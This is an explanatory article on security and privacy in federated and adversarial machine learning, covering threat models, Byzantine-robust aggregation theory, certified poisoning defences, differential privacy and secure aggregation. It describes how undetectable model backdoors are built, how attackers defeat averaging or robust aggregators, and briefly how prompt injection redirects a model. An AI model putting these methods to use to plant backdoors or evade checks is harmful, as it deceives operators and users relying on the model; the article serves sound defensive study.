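# Trustworthiness of AI systems when participants may be adversarial: security and privacy

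## Who takes part in an AI system and how each can attack it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Unlike in ordinary computer security, the attacker exploits the learning itself and need not break into anything. A participant is any party whose data, computation, model, feedback or input the system relies on. Participants include people whose records the system learns from, organisations that do part of the training, firms that sell access to it, and users who send it inputs. The operator seldom controls all of them, and any of them may try to corrupt the system's behaviour or learn information it should keep secret.

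*Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* (2025) describes how departments at eight German university hospitals jointly trained a model to read CT scans of the heart. No scan left its hospital. Each site trained a copy of the model on its own scans and sent the copy to a server at Heidelberg University. The server averaged the copies and sent the average back for another round of training, for 20 rounds in all. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* (2026) lists similar hospital projects for breast imaging, MRI and tissue slides.

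Now suppose a company offers the finished heart model to other clinics over the internet. The patients and staff who produce the scans are data authors, and a radiologist who marks the narrowed arteries is a labeller. Each hospital is a training client, and the machine in Heidelberg is the coordinating server. Developers often start from a model that someone else trained, so there may also be a model supplier. The company is the service provider, and a doctor who uploads a scan is a user. If the service also includes a language model that reads referral letters or searches the web, whoever wrote the letter or web page can also attack the system through that text.

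### What trustworthiness covers

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" in their shared vocabulary, *Trustworthiness* (2022). The term covers many characteristics, including accuracy, safety, transparency and usability, and which ones matter depends on the product. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) group the requirements for AI into six: human oversight, fairness, transparency, robustness, privacy and security, and accountability. Hostile participants mainly affect robustness and privacy and security, so a heart model that withstands every known attack could still be unfair, serving women worse than men.

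ISO/IEC take "verifiable" in the definition to include measurement and demonstration by objective evidence. Eight hospitals that only assume the others are honest therefore do not have a trustworthy system in this sense, even if all eight are honest.

Security specialists divide what an attacker can harm into integrity, availability and confidentiality. In a diagnostic system, integrity fails when the model gives wrong diagnoses that suit the attacker, availability fails when doctors cannot get a timely or usable answer, and confidentiality fails when somebody learns a patient's data or the owner's model. ISO/IEC use "integrity" in two senses. Data have integrity if nobody has altered them without authorization, while a system has integrity if it is accurate and complete. A scan that its author falsified from the start meets the definition for data, because nobody altered it afterwards, but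 it still damages the integrity of the system.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks in nearly the same way. Its guide, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "privacy" where most security specialists say "confidentiality". It also adds a fourth goal for systems that generate text or images: misuse, in which a user gets around the restrictions the owner has placed on the model.

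### Training, alone and in a federation

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a computer feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. The gradient gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The computer then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The new parameters are w − η∇L(w), where w is the current parameters, η is the step size and ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss L. The computer repeats these steps many times on many examples to produce a trained model.

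Anyone who influences the training examples influences the model's parameters. The gradient computed from an example also contains information about that example. For example, a simple model might multiply each feature of a patient's record x by a parameter and add up the results. If w is the vector of parameters, y is the correct answer and the loss is the squared error, the gradient is 2(w·x − y)x, which is the patient's record multiplied by a single number. Large neural networks obscure this information considerably, but they do not reliably remove it.

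Federated learning is joint training in which clients keep their data and send only updates, an update being the change to the parameters that a client computes on its own data. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break one round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients.
2. Those clients download the current model.
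3. Each trains it for a while on its own data and so obtains an update.
4. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them.
5. The server applies the result to the shared model, and the next round begins.

A phone maker may draw 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a pool of a million to ten billion, whereas a federation of organisations typically has between 2 and 100 members. Avent and colleagues note that an attacker who controls one phone may be insignificant, while one who controls a single organisation could have enormous influence. A phone will probably take part only once, but a hospital takes part in every round and can adjust its attack as training goes on.

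Keeping data with each participant helps privacy but does not guarantee it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) observe in *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* that an update can contain no more information than the data behind it, and usually contains much less. But they also warn that an attacker may be able to reconstruct the raw data approximately. Engineers therefore add protections such as secure aggregation and differential privacy. Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single one. Differential privacy guarantees that one person's data barely changes the probability of any output.

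### Threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Calling a system secure without specifying a threat model is nearly meaningless, because the same system may be secure against a nosy administrator but not against two hospitals acting together.

An attacker aims to harm a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality, either generally or in a few chosen cases. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but they recommend white-box analysis for testing a system against the worst case. In federated learning, the normal case is close to the worst case, because the server sends the current parameters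 to every selected client. An attacker may also know which defence a system uses, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive.

For systems that classify or predict, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers by whether they control training data, labels, model parameters, inputs or source code, or can only send queries. For generative systems, they add control over the documents and web pages a model reads.

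Adversarial participants differ in how far they depart from the protocol. An honest-but-curious participant follows it but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. A Byzantine participant may send anything and may collude with others. The term comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine fault can produce arbitrary output, so a guarantee against Byzantine clients covers malfunctioning machines as well as dishonest participants.

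Most designs assume a mix of curious and malicious participants. In *No Vandalism* (2024), a scheme for private and robust federated learning, the server is curious but follows the protocol and colludes with nobody. The clients are also curious, and some may be malicious. The scheme splits secrets so that any t clients together can rebuild one, and it tolerates up to t − 1 malicious clients working together. *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) also considers an analyst who tries to learn about individuals using only what the training releases.

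A protocol that is secure against each party acting alone can fail when parties collude. Suppose secure aggregation gives the Heidelberg server only the sum of eight hospitals' updates. If the server colludes with seven of the hospitals, it can subtract their updates from the sum to get the eighth. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) notes that no scheme that computes the sum can prevent this, but considers such collusion hardly realistic when there are many clients and they are far apart. That assumption may not hold with only eight clients.

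An attacker may also join under many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. This undermines any guarantee that depends on the share of malicious clients, such as "safe if fewer than a fifth of clients are malicious". The German heart project required passwords and accepted connections only from listed internet addresses. These measures keep out strangers with invented names, but they don't protect against a member hospital that cheats or one whose computers an intruder has taken over.

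### The attacks

Poisoning corrupts a model through the data or updates used to train it. A labeller can poison a model by marking diseased arteries as healthy, and a training client can send a harmful update directly. Sending a harmful update is at least as powerful as poisoning the client's data, because that data affects the server's model only through the client's update.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. Poisoning can make the heart model output "healthy" whenever a scan has a small mark in the corner. Ordinary accuracy tests will not reveal this backdoor because the model diagnoses unmarked scans as usual.

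Evasion alters an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output. For example, an attacker might change the pixels of a medical scan too slightly for a doctor to notice. Poisoning, by contrast, changes the model itself. To use a backdoor, an attacker usually needs access both during training, to plant the behaviour, and afterwards, to present an input containing the trigger. Some backdoors need access only during training. Avent and colleagues describe one that makes a model classify all green cars as birds, without the attacker having to alter any photograph later.

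Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence hidden in a referral letter can act as a command. Unlike evasion, which makes a model misread its input, prompt injection can give the model a different task, such as forwarding the patient's file. The user may type the text directly. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text, and the user is often the victim.

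Membership inference means determining whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record and learns only whether it was included, but if everyone in the training set had a rare disease, a person's inclusion reveals that they had it too.

Training data extraction means making a model reproduce records it was trained on. The attacker learns a record's contents without needing to have it beforehand. Extraction can be combined with membership inference. Researchers have prompted a language model for large amounts of text, then used membership inference to identify passages from its training data.

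Gradient inversion reconstructs a client's data from the update the client sent. The attacker must see an update, so the coordinating server can carry out this attack but a doctor who only queries the finished service cannot.

Model extraction means copying a model, or learning its parameters, by querying it. This harms the owner first, but an attacker who has the parameters can then prepare white-box attacks on everyone who uses the original model.

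| Role | Possible attack | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Data author | Poisoned records, including backdoors | Integrity, availability |
| Labeller | Wrong labels | Integrity, availability |
| Training client | Poisoned updates; inferring other clients' data from the shared model | All three |
| Coordinating server | Gradient inversion; tampering with the combined model | Confidentiality, integrity |
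| Model supplier | A model with a backdoor already inside | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Service provider | Reading users' inputs; running a different model from the one it sells | Confidentiality, integrity |
| User | Evasion; direct prompt injection; membership inference; extraction of data or model; queries that exhaust computing power | All three |
| Author of content the model reads | Indirect prompt injection | All three |

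### The honest outlier

Suppose that one of the eight hospitals treats only children. Its scans show small hearts, many with defects from birth, so its updates move the model in a different direction from the other hospitals' updates. Researchers call such differences between honest clients heterogeneity. This is a serious problem for robust aggregators, which are rules for combining updates that limit the influence of outliers, for example by taking the median instead of the average. A strict rule will largely ignore the children's hospital, so the model may perform worst on the kinds of patients that only that hospital has data on. A lenient rule lets the hospital's updates influence the model, but it allows a Byzantine client just as much influence.

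An attacker's updates also don't have to look unusual. Avent and colleagues note that malicious clients who know the honest updates can match them in size and spread. Detection is also hard outside federations. Vassilev and colleagues report a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without some assumption about the attack. Inspecting each hospital's update separately might help, but secure aggregation is designed to prevent that.

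Every defence rests on some assumption about how much honest participants differ or how many participants lie. A theorem makes these assumptions explicit and holds for every attack that fits them, including attacks nobody has thought of. But a hospital cannot use the theorem to check whether its partners meet the assumptions. There are also too few such theorems. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proof that cryptographers look for, and many defences are used because they appear to work.

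Controlled experiments test whether an attack appears to work, typically by measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. A high rate shows that the attack is possible under the test conditions. A low rate is weaker evidence because a better attack may exist, and it is most informative when the attack was adaptive.

Laboratory results don't show how often people encounter these attacks. Measurements of the live web can show how much hostile content is there, or how cheaply someone could place it, but not whether it would work against a given model. Auditors test real services, but only from outside and only with the queries they send. An incident report proves that an attack took place, but counting reports doesn't give the rate of attacks, because unnoticed attacks are never reported. Surveys show what practitioners fear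 and which protections they say they have installed, but either may be a poor indication of their actual risk.

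## What theory says about learning from participants who lie

A coordinating server usually combines its clients' updates by averaging them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine client can then dictate the result. If there are n clients and the attacker wants the average to equal U, it sends n·U minus the sum of the other clients' updates. The honest updates cancel out, leaving an average of exactly U. For example, if nine honest clients send numbers that add up to 9 and the attacker wants an average of −100, it sends −1,009. Giving the clients different fixed weights doesn't help, because the attacker can account for them. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other updates, but an attacker that can only guess them will still get an average close to U.

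### Rules that resist outliers

An update contains one number for each model parameter, often millions in all. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median returns the middle of the values the clients sent. The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest, where f is the number of Byzantine clients the rule should withstand.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, adopts one client's whole update. For each client, the server adds up the squared distances from that client's update to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, and it picks the client with the smallest total. If the server counted the distances to all the other updates, two attackers could control which update it picked. One would send a far-off update to pull the centre of the group towards it, and the other would send an update at that new centre, which the server would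 pick.

Suppose ten clients are training a model with one parameter. Eight are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. Two attackers each send −50. The plain mean of all ten updates is −9.2. The median and the trimmed mean with f = 2 are both 0.95. Krum picks one of the updates equal to 1.0.

Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 clients when f of them are attackers, and it requires the honest updates to agree closely. With two attackers among ten clients, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. Gradients shrink as training approaches a good model, so the guarantee eventually stops holding unless the clients use more and more data for each update.

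*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines a robust aggregator in a way that covers all three rules. Let F be the rule's output. For any group of n − f updates, let m be their mean and V their variance, the average squared distance from m. The rule is (f, κ)-robust if the squared distance between F and m is at most κ·V for every such group. The bound must hold for every group because the server can't identify the honest one. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and smaller is better.

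No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). The table compares this lower bound with the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues proved for the three rules. It uses the constants listed in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025).

| Rule | Proven κ, 2 attackers among 10 | Proven κ, 1 attacker among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 7.1 | 4.1 |
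| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Krum | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Floor for any rule | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The median and Krum barely improve when attackers become rare. Krum returns a single client's update, which can be far from the honest mean even if every client is honest, and a median does not depend on how far a minority of updates is from the rest.

### The heterogeneity limit

Now suppose that six honest clients send 1 and two honest clients send −1 because their patients are different. Both attackers send 1. The honest mean is 0.5, but the trimmed mean discards both −1s and two of the 1s, and returns 1.0. The median and Krum also return 1.0. The attackers have pulled the result away from the honest mean by copying the majority, and the only outliers are the two honest clients that sent −1.

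A better aggregation rule wouldn't solve this. The server receives eight 1s and two −1s, and it would receive the same values if all eight honest clients sent 1 and the two attackers sent −1. In that case V is zero, so a robust aggregator has to return 1.0. It must therefore return 1.0 in the original case too, where the squared error is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.75. Their ratio is one third, the floor in the table.

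The same argument implies a limit on what training can achieve. The usual measure of error is the squared length of the average honest gradient at the final model, which would be zero if training had settled at the right place. G² is an upper bound on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, so it measures their heterogeneity. With f liars among n clients, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/(n − f))·G². Allouah and colleagues write the limit as (f/n)·G², which is the same order when f is below n/2.

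To see why, suppose that n − f clients have gradient a and f clients have gradient b. If the f clients are lying, the honest average is a. If they are honest and f of the others are lying, the honest average is a + (f/(n − f))·(b − a). Liars can compute their updates from invented data exactly as an honest client would, so the server gets the same messages in both cases, in every round, and must end up with the same model. In one of the two cases, the error is therefore at least half the gap between the averages. Squaring half the gap gives f/(4(n − 2f)) times the honest variance, which is at least a quarter of (f/(n − f))·G². Extra rounds or computing power can't help, because the server still can't tell which case it is in.

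No method works once half the clients may be lying (f ≥ n/2). If five clients send 1 and five send −1,000, the server cannot tell which five are honest. Because −1,000 could be any number, the server's error has no limit, even with no heterogeneity among the honest clients.

Allouah and colleagues proved that when f is below n/2, gradient descent with a robust aggregator keeps the squared gradient error under 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. If the honest clients' gradients are identical, G is zero and the attackers can only slow training down. Otherwise, the 4κG² term remains however long training lasts. An aggregator whose κ is of order f/n matches the limit up to a constant factor.

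### Getting closer to the limit

Honest clients' updates differ partly because each is computed from a small random sample of data, and partly because the clients' patients differ. With momentum, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. This reduces the random variation, so malicious updates are harder to disguise as honest ones. Noise added for privacy makes updates vary more, which is one reason privacy and robustness conflict.

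Bucketing sorts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. These averages differ less from one another than the original updates do, but one attacker now corrupts the average of its whole group. With ten clients in pairs, three attackers can corrupt three of the five averages, which is a majority. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that pairing can reduce the share of attackers a rule withstands from a half to a quarter.

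Allouah and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting itself, before the server applies a rule such as the median. In the example with two attackers at −50, each honest update becomes the mean of all eight honest ones, so the median rises from 0.95 to exactly 1.0. In the example with copied updates, mixing still gives 1.0 instead of 0.5, as the limit requires.

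Mixing brings the κ of any standard rule down to the optimal order, f/n, but with a large constant. With one attacker among 100 clients, mixing lowers the proven coefficient for the median from 4.1 to about 0.4. With two among ten, it raises the coefficient from 7.1 to about 16. The condition that Wang and colleagues give for mixing to improve the guarantee always requires fewer than one ninth of the clients to be Byzantine, so it fails for eight hospitals if one of them cheats. Mixing might still help those hospitals in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

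Clipping, another popular defence, shortens any update that lies too far from the current estimate. Wang and colleagues show that clipping around a moving centre can leave a bias, because attackers who all push in one direction still contribute a little each. In their example, nine attackers among 19 clients pull the estimate away from the honest mean even if it starts there. Wang and colleagues propose giving distant updates no weight, which removes the bias in the example but can also exclude honest clients with unusual data, such as a children's hospital.

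A fixed G can also be too simple a description of heterogeneity. Some analyses let the variance of honest gradients grow with the average gradient, by B² times its squared length. The largest share of attackers that any algorithm can withstand is then 1/(2 + B²) rather than a half. If B² is 2, that share is a quarter. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) explains where B² and G² come from in linear regression. B² falls in proportion to the number of fresh records each client uses per round, so more data raises the threshold towards a half. G² includes differences between the clients' true relationships between inputs and outcomes, which more data doesn't reduce. For example, the same symptom might predict disease in adults but not in children. The analysis assumes standardised inputs and new data in every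 round.

The clients can avoid this part of the error if they don't all have to use the same model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* by Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), each client fits its own final layer, and the server robustly aggregates only the layers below, which turn raw inputs into features. A children's hospital could share the layers that measure a heart and keep its own rule for judging the measurements. Under the paper's assumptions, the lasting error from heterogeneity disappears, and the remaining error shrinks with more data or more rounds. The central assumption is that one set of features suits every honest client. If children's scans need different features, honest clients will again disagree about the shared layers.

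### Guessing how many clients lie

The server has to choose f without knowing its true value. Chen and colleagues proved that guessing too low can lead to an arbitrarily large error. For example, if two attackers send −50 and the server trims only one value from each end, one −50 survives and the trimmed mean is −5.4. The attackers can lower the mean without limit by sending numbers further below zero.

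Guessing too high is safer but still adds error. If the server allows for g liars and there are really f, the best possible κ is of order g/(n − f − g). With two liars among ten clients, this expression is 0.33 for a guess of two, 0.6 for three and 1 for four. Allowing for liars can add error even when nobody lies. Suppose ten honest clients send values, eight of them 1 and two of them −1. The true mean is 0.6, but a trimmed mean set to tolerate two liars returns 1.0 because it discards the values from the two clients whose data were unusual.

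### Certificates against poisoned records

Robust aggregators limit the damage from clients who send bad updates. When a model is trained on data collected in one place, the danger is poisoned records, and a different method gives exact guarantees. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each record to a part using only the record's own contents, so adding or deleting a record changes only one part and at most one vote.

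Suppose 71 of 101 classifiers vote that a scan is "diseased" and 30 vote "healthy". An attacker who inserts 20 poisoned records can change at most 20 votes, which leaves "diseased" ahead by 51 to 50. Inserting 21 might change the answer, so the certificate for this scan is 20 insertions or deletions. Altering a record amounts to deleting one and inserting another, possibly in a different part, so the certificate covers only ten alterations. It holds whatever the poisoned records contain, even if the attacker knows everything about the method.

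Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Both sets have at least 50,000 training images, and the difference comes largely from how many a classifier needs. Splitting the training data into more parts forces an attacker to change more votes, but leaves each classifier with less data to learn from. A classifier can learn to recognise digits from a few dozen images, but needs many more for photographs.

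*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures more generally that if a task needs at least m clean records to learn, a training set of N records can withstand only about N/m poisoned ones. If that is true, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each classifier learns from as little data as possible. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat larger certificates by using each record to train several classifiers.

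*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on clean data. The certificate guarantees only that poisoning hasn't changed the answer, which may be wrong even without poisoning. Its limit is a number of records, so a single data supplier who contributes thousands of them can exceed it.

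### Backdoors that no test can find

A malicious trainer has more power than someone who can only add records. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor in the model so that it can sell applicants a way to get approved by changing a few digits of their applications. The paper proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the bank can test the model before using it and still fail to find the backdoor.

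One construction works for any model and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The firm adds a signature checker to the model and treats some of the input's digits as a message and others as a signature. An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the model behaves normally. When the signature is valid, the checker replaces the model's output with the one the firm wants. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, and seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help. But the construction doesn't hide the checker, so a bank that inspects the model's code or parameters might notice it.

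The other construction keeps the backdoor hidden even if the bank sees every parameter and all the training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks. One such network multiplies the input by many random vectors, takes the cosine of each product, and adds the cosines using learned weights. The sign of the total determines the answer. The firm trains the network exactly as instructed, but draws the random vectors from a distribution with a secret direction built in. Adding a small secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips its sign and reverses the decision. To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to tell these vectors from truly random ones. This is the continuous learning-with-errors problem, which is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. This backdoor is easier to steal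 than the one with signatures, because anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction for simple networks a proof of concept. It doesn't cover deep networks in which training changes all the layers, as it normally does.

The theorem depends on lattice problems being hard to solve, and two recent announcements bear on that assumption. In April 2024 a paper claimed a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors. Schneier on Security's *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024) records that the paper's author withdrew the claim within days, after two researchers found a bug in step nine. In November 2026 Anthropic released quantum algorithms that exploit the extra algebraic structure of some lattices. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026)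 explains that standard encryption schemes use structured lattices for efficiency, while generic lattices lack this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its results strengthen the case for relying on them. The backdoor proof relies on arbitrary lattices, so its assumption still stands.

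OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't break the proof either. That hypothesis held that certain logic problems need exponential time, whereas undetectability only requires that no polynomial-time test exists. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory, so it has no practical effect on detection. The signature construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and these need not involve lattices. A version for networks with one layer of ReLU units, a common building block, depends instead on the difficulty of finding a large clique hidden in a random graph, which the lattice results don't directly affect.

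An attacker who can only poison data can't hide a backdoor in this way. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that reach a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such a backdoor works only if the model learns the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs during training. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but couldn't be reconstructed. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to get them.

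### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. Two applications that differ only slightly then get nearly the same answer, whatever the model contains. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and a firm that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change. Ordinary retraining is less promising, because the paper shows how to rebuild any network so that further gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

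Another approach, random self-correction, relies on knowledge about the correct answers rather than about the model. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input. The bank picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and r instead of x, and subtracts the answers, because f(x + r) − f(r) equals f(x). These inputs look random and are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model's answers are usually right, and repeating the procedure filters out the errors. A similar method works for polynomials of low degree. The bank doesn't need to know whether the model has a backdoor, but it does need to know that the correct answers have this form, and it's hard to see how anyone could establish that for loans or heart scans.

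### Worst cases and likely attackers

Blanchard and colleagues assume attackers who know the aggregation rule and every honest update, and who coordinate perfectly. A guarantee against them also holds against weaker attackers. The impossibility results, however, show only that some attack causes harm on some honest data, and a particular federation may never face that attack or have such data. An attacker who doesn't know the honest updates may do much less harm, but only experiments can show how much less.

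The server can't apply the formulas to its own case, because both f and G depend on which clients are honest. It can measure how much all the updates differ, but attackers can inflate that measurement by sending extreme updates, or make the clients look more alike than they are by copying the majority.

A small gradient error doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because the theorems on robust aggregators concern only the average loss on honest clients' data. Chen and colleagues exclude targeted attacks and analyze only attacks on overall performance.

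The theorem on undetectable backdoors means that a clinic choosing a supplier can't be sure a model is clean even if it passes every test. The theorem doesn't show how likely a supplier is to plant a backdoor. A supplier may have a reputation to lose, and a dishonest one may not bother with the cryptography needed to hide a backdoor if its customers never look for one.

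## What theory says about keeping participants' data private

Robust aggregators such as the trimmed mean compare individual updates, so the server has to see each one, which can reveal information about the client's data. The two main protections are differential privacy, which adds noise, and secure aggregation, which hides individual updates. Both make it harder to detect participants who lie.

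### Differential privacy

Suppose two training sets are identical except for one patient's scan. Training is differentially private if its output gives an observer little help in telling which set the algorithm used. Formally, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs.

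A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With δ at zero, an ε of 0.1 lets one record raise the probability of an output by at most 11%, while an ε of 1 lets one record almost triple that probability. The δ is an allowance for failure. An algorithm that publishes its entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, meets the definition with ε = 0. Engineers should therefore keep δ far below one divided by the number of records.

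This version of the definition protects a single record. If a patient has ten scans in the data, a guarantee of ε = 0.5 per scan weakens to ε = 5 for the patient. Participant-level privacy, usually called user-level privacy, lets D and D′ differ in everything that one participant contributed, such as all the text one person typed on a phone keyboard or one hospital's whole archive in a federation of hospitals.

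Training usually gets record-level privacy from clipping and noise:

1. The client draws a random batch of its records and computes a separate gradient for each.
2. It shortens every gradient longer than a chosen length C to exactly C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It averages the clipped gradients. In a batch of 100, replacing one record now moves the average by at most 2C/100, or 0.02.
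4. It adds random Gaussian noise to every entry of the average, scaled to that largest possible movement.

Each round of training reveals a little more about the data, so the noise needed for a fixed ε grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Further processing of the noisy output can't weaken the guarantee, however much computing power or outside knowledge an attacker has. To protect privacy at the participant level, the same method clips each client's whole contribution and hides it with noise.

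*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two places to add the noise. In central differential privacy, a trusted server adds it to the combined update. In local differential privacy, each client adds it before sending anything, which also protects the client from the server. The local version reduces accuracy much more. With 100 clients, one participant can move the average by at most 2C/100 but can change its own message by 2C, so each message needs 100 times as much noise. Because each client's noise is independent, averaging the messages reduces it only tenfold, so the result is ten times as noisy as in the central version.

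### What epsilon means for an attacker

In membership inference, the true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly accuses. *That which we call private* (2019) gives a limit that links them:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

This follows from the definition. Let S be the set of outputs that make the attacker answer "member", D a dataset with the record, and D′ one without it.

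The table shows the limit for an attacker who tolerates a false positive rate of 0.1%. It also shows how often an attacker can guess correctly when a record is equally likely to be in or out, using the formula 1/(1 + e^−ε) from *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024). Both columns leave out δ.

| ε | Highest true positive rate | Most correct guesses at even odds |
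|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 62% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so the formula allows a true positive rate of 298%, which rules out nothing.

Training with ε = 8 can still give some protection. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, point out that a single (ε, δ) pair can fail to rule out accurate attacks that most practical algorithms prevent. For example, suppose an algorithm adds Gaussian noise once, using just enough to achieve ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. A calculation based on the noise, rather than only on the (ε, δ) pair, shows that an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 8% of members. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting μ, which measures how far one record can shift the output relative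 to the noise.

Real attackers also usually know less than the definition assumes. Differential privacy must hold even against someone who knows every record except one. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* considers an attacker who knows only a pool of candidate records, a random half of which the algorithm used. The paper constructs an algorithm that has no finite ε, yet this attacker can guess a candidate's membership correctly at most two thirds of the time. A large ε therefore guarantees little privacy, but it isn't evidence that an attack will succeed.

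### Secure aggregation

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 3, 5 and 7, and the server needs only their sum. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, as on a clock with 100 hours. Say the masks are 20 for A and B, 40 for A and C, and 11 for B and C.

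| Client | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +20 +40 | 63 |
| B | 5 | −20 +11 | 96 |
| C | 7 | −40 −11 | 56 |

The messages add up to 215, which wraps around to 15, the correct sum. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. A's message of 63 would be just as likely if A held 90 instead of 3, so the server learns nothing from that message alone. In federated learning, clients mask every parameter of their updates this way. If a phone disconnects partway through, its masks no longer cancel, so practical protocols let the remaining clients help the server remove them.

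The sum still reveals some information about the clients' values. Client A knows its own value, so once it learns the total, it can work out that B's and C's values add up to 12. Comparing rounds can expose a single client's value. If C skips the next round while A and B send the same values, the total falls by 7, which is C's value. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop the finished model from reproducing training data.

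Differential privacy adds noise to limit what the result reveals, while secure aggregation keeps the result exact and limits who sees the values behind it. The two work well together because each client can add a small amount of noise before masking its update, and the sum then contains about as much noise as a trusted server would have added. *PRECAD* (2021) combines them by splitting each update between two servers. Neither server can read an update, and differential privacy bounds what the sum leaks, but the scheme fails if the servers collude.

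### Checking an update without seeing it

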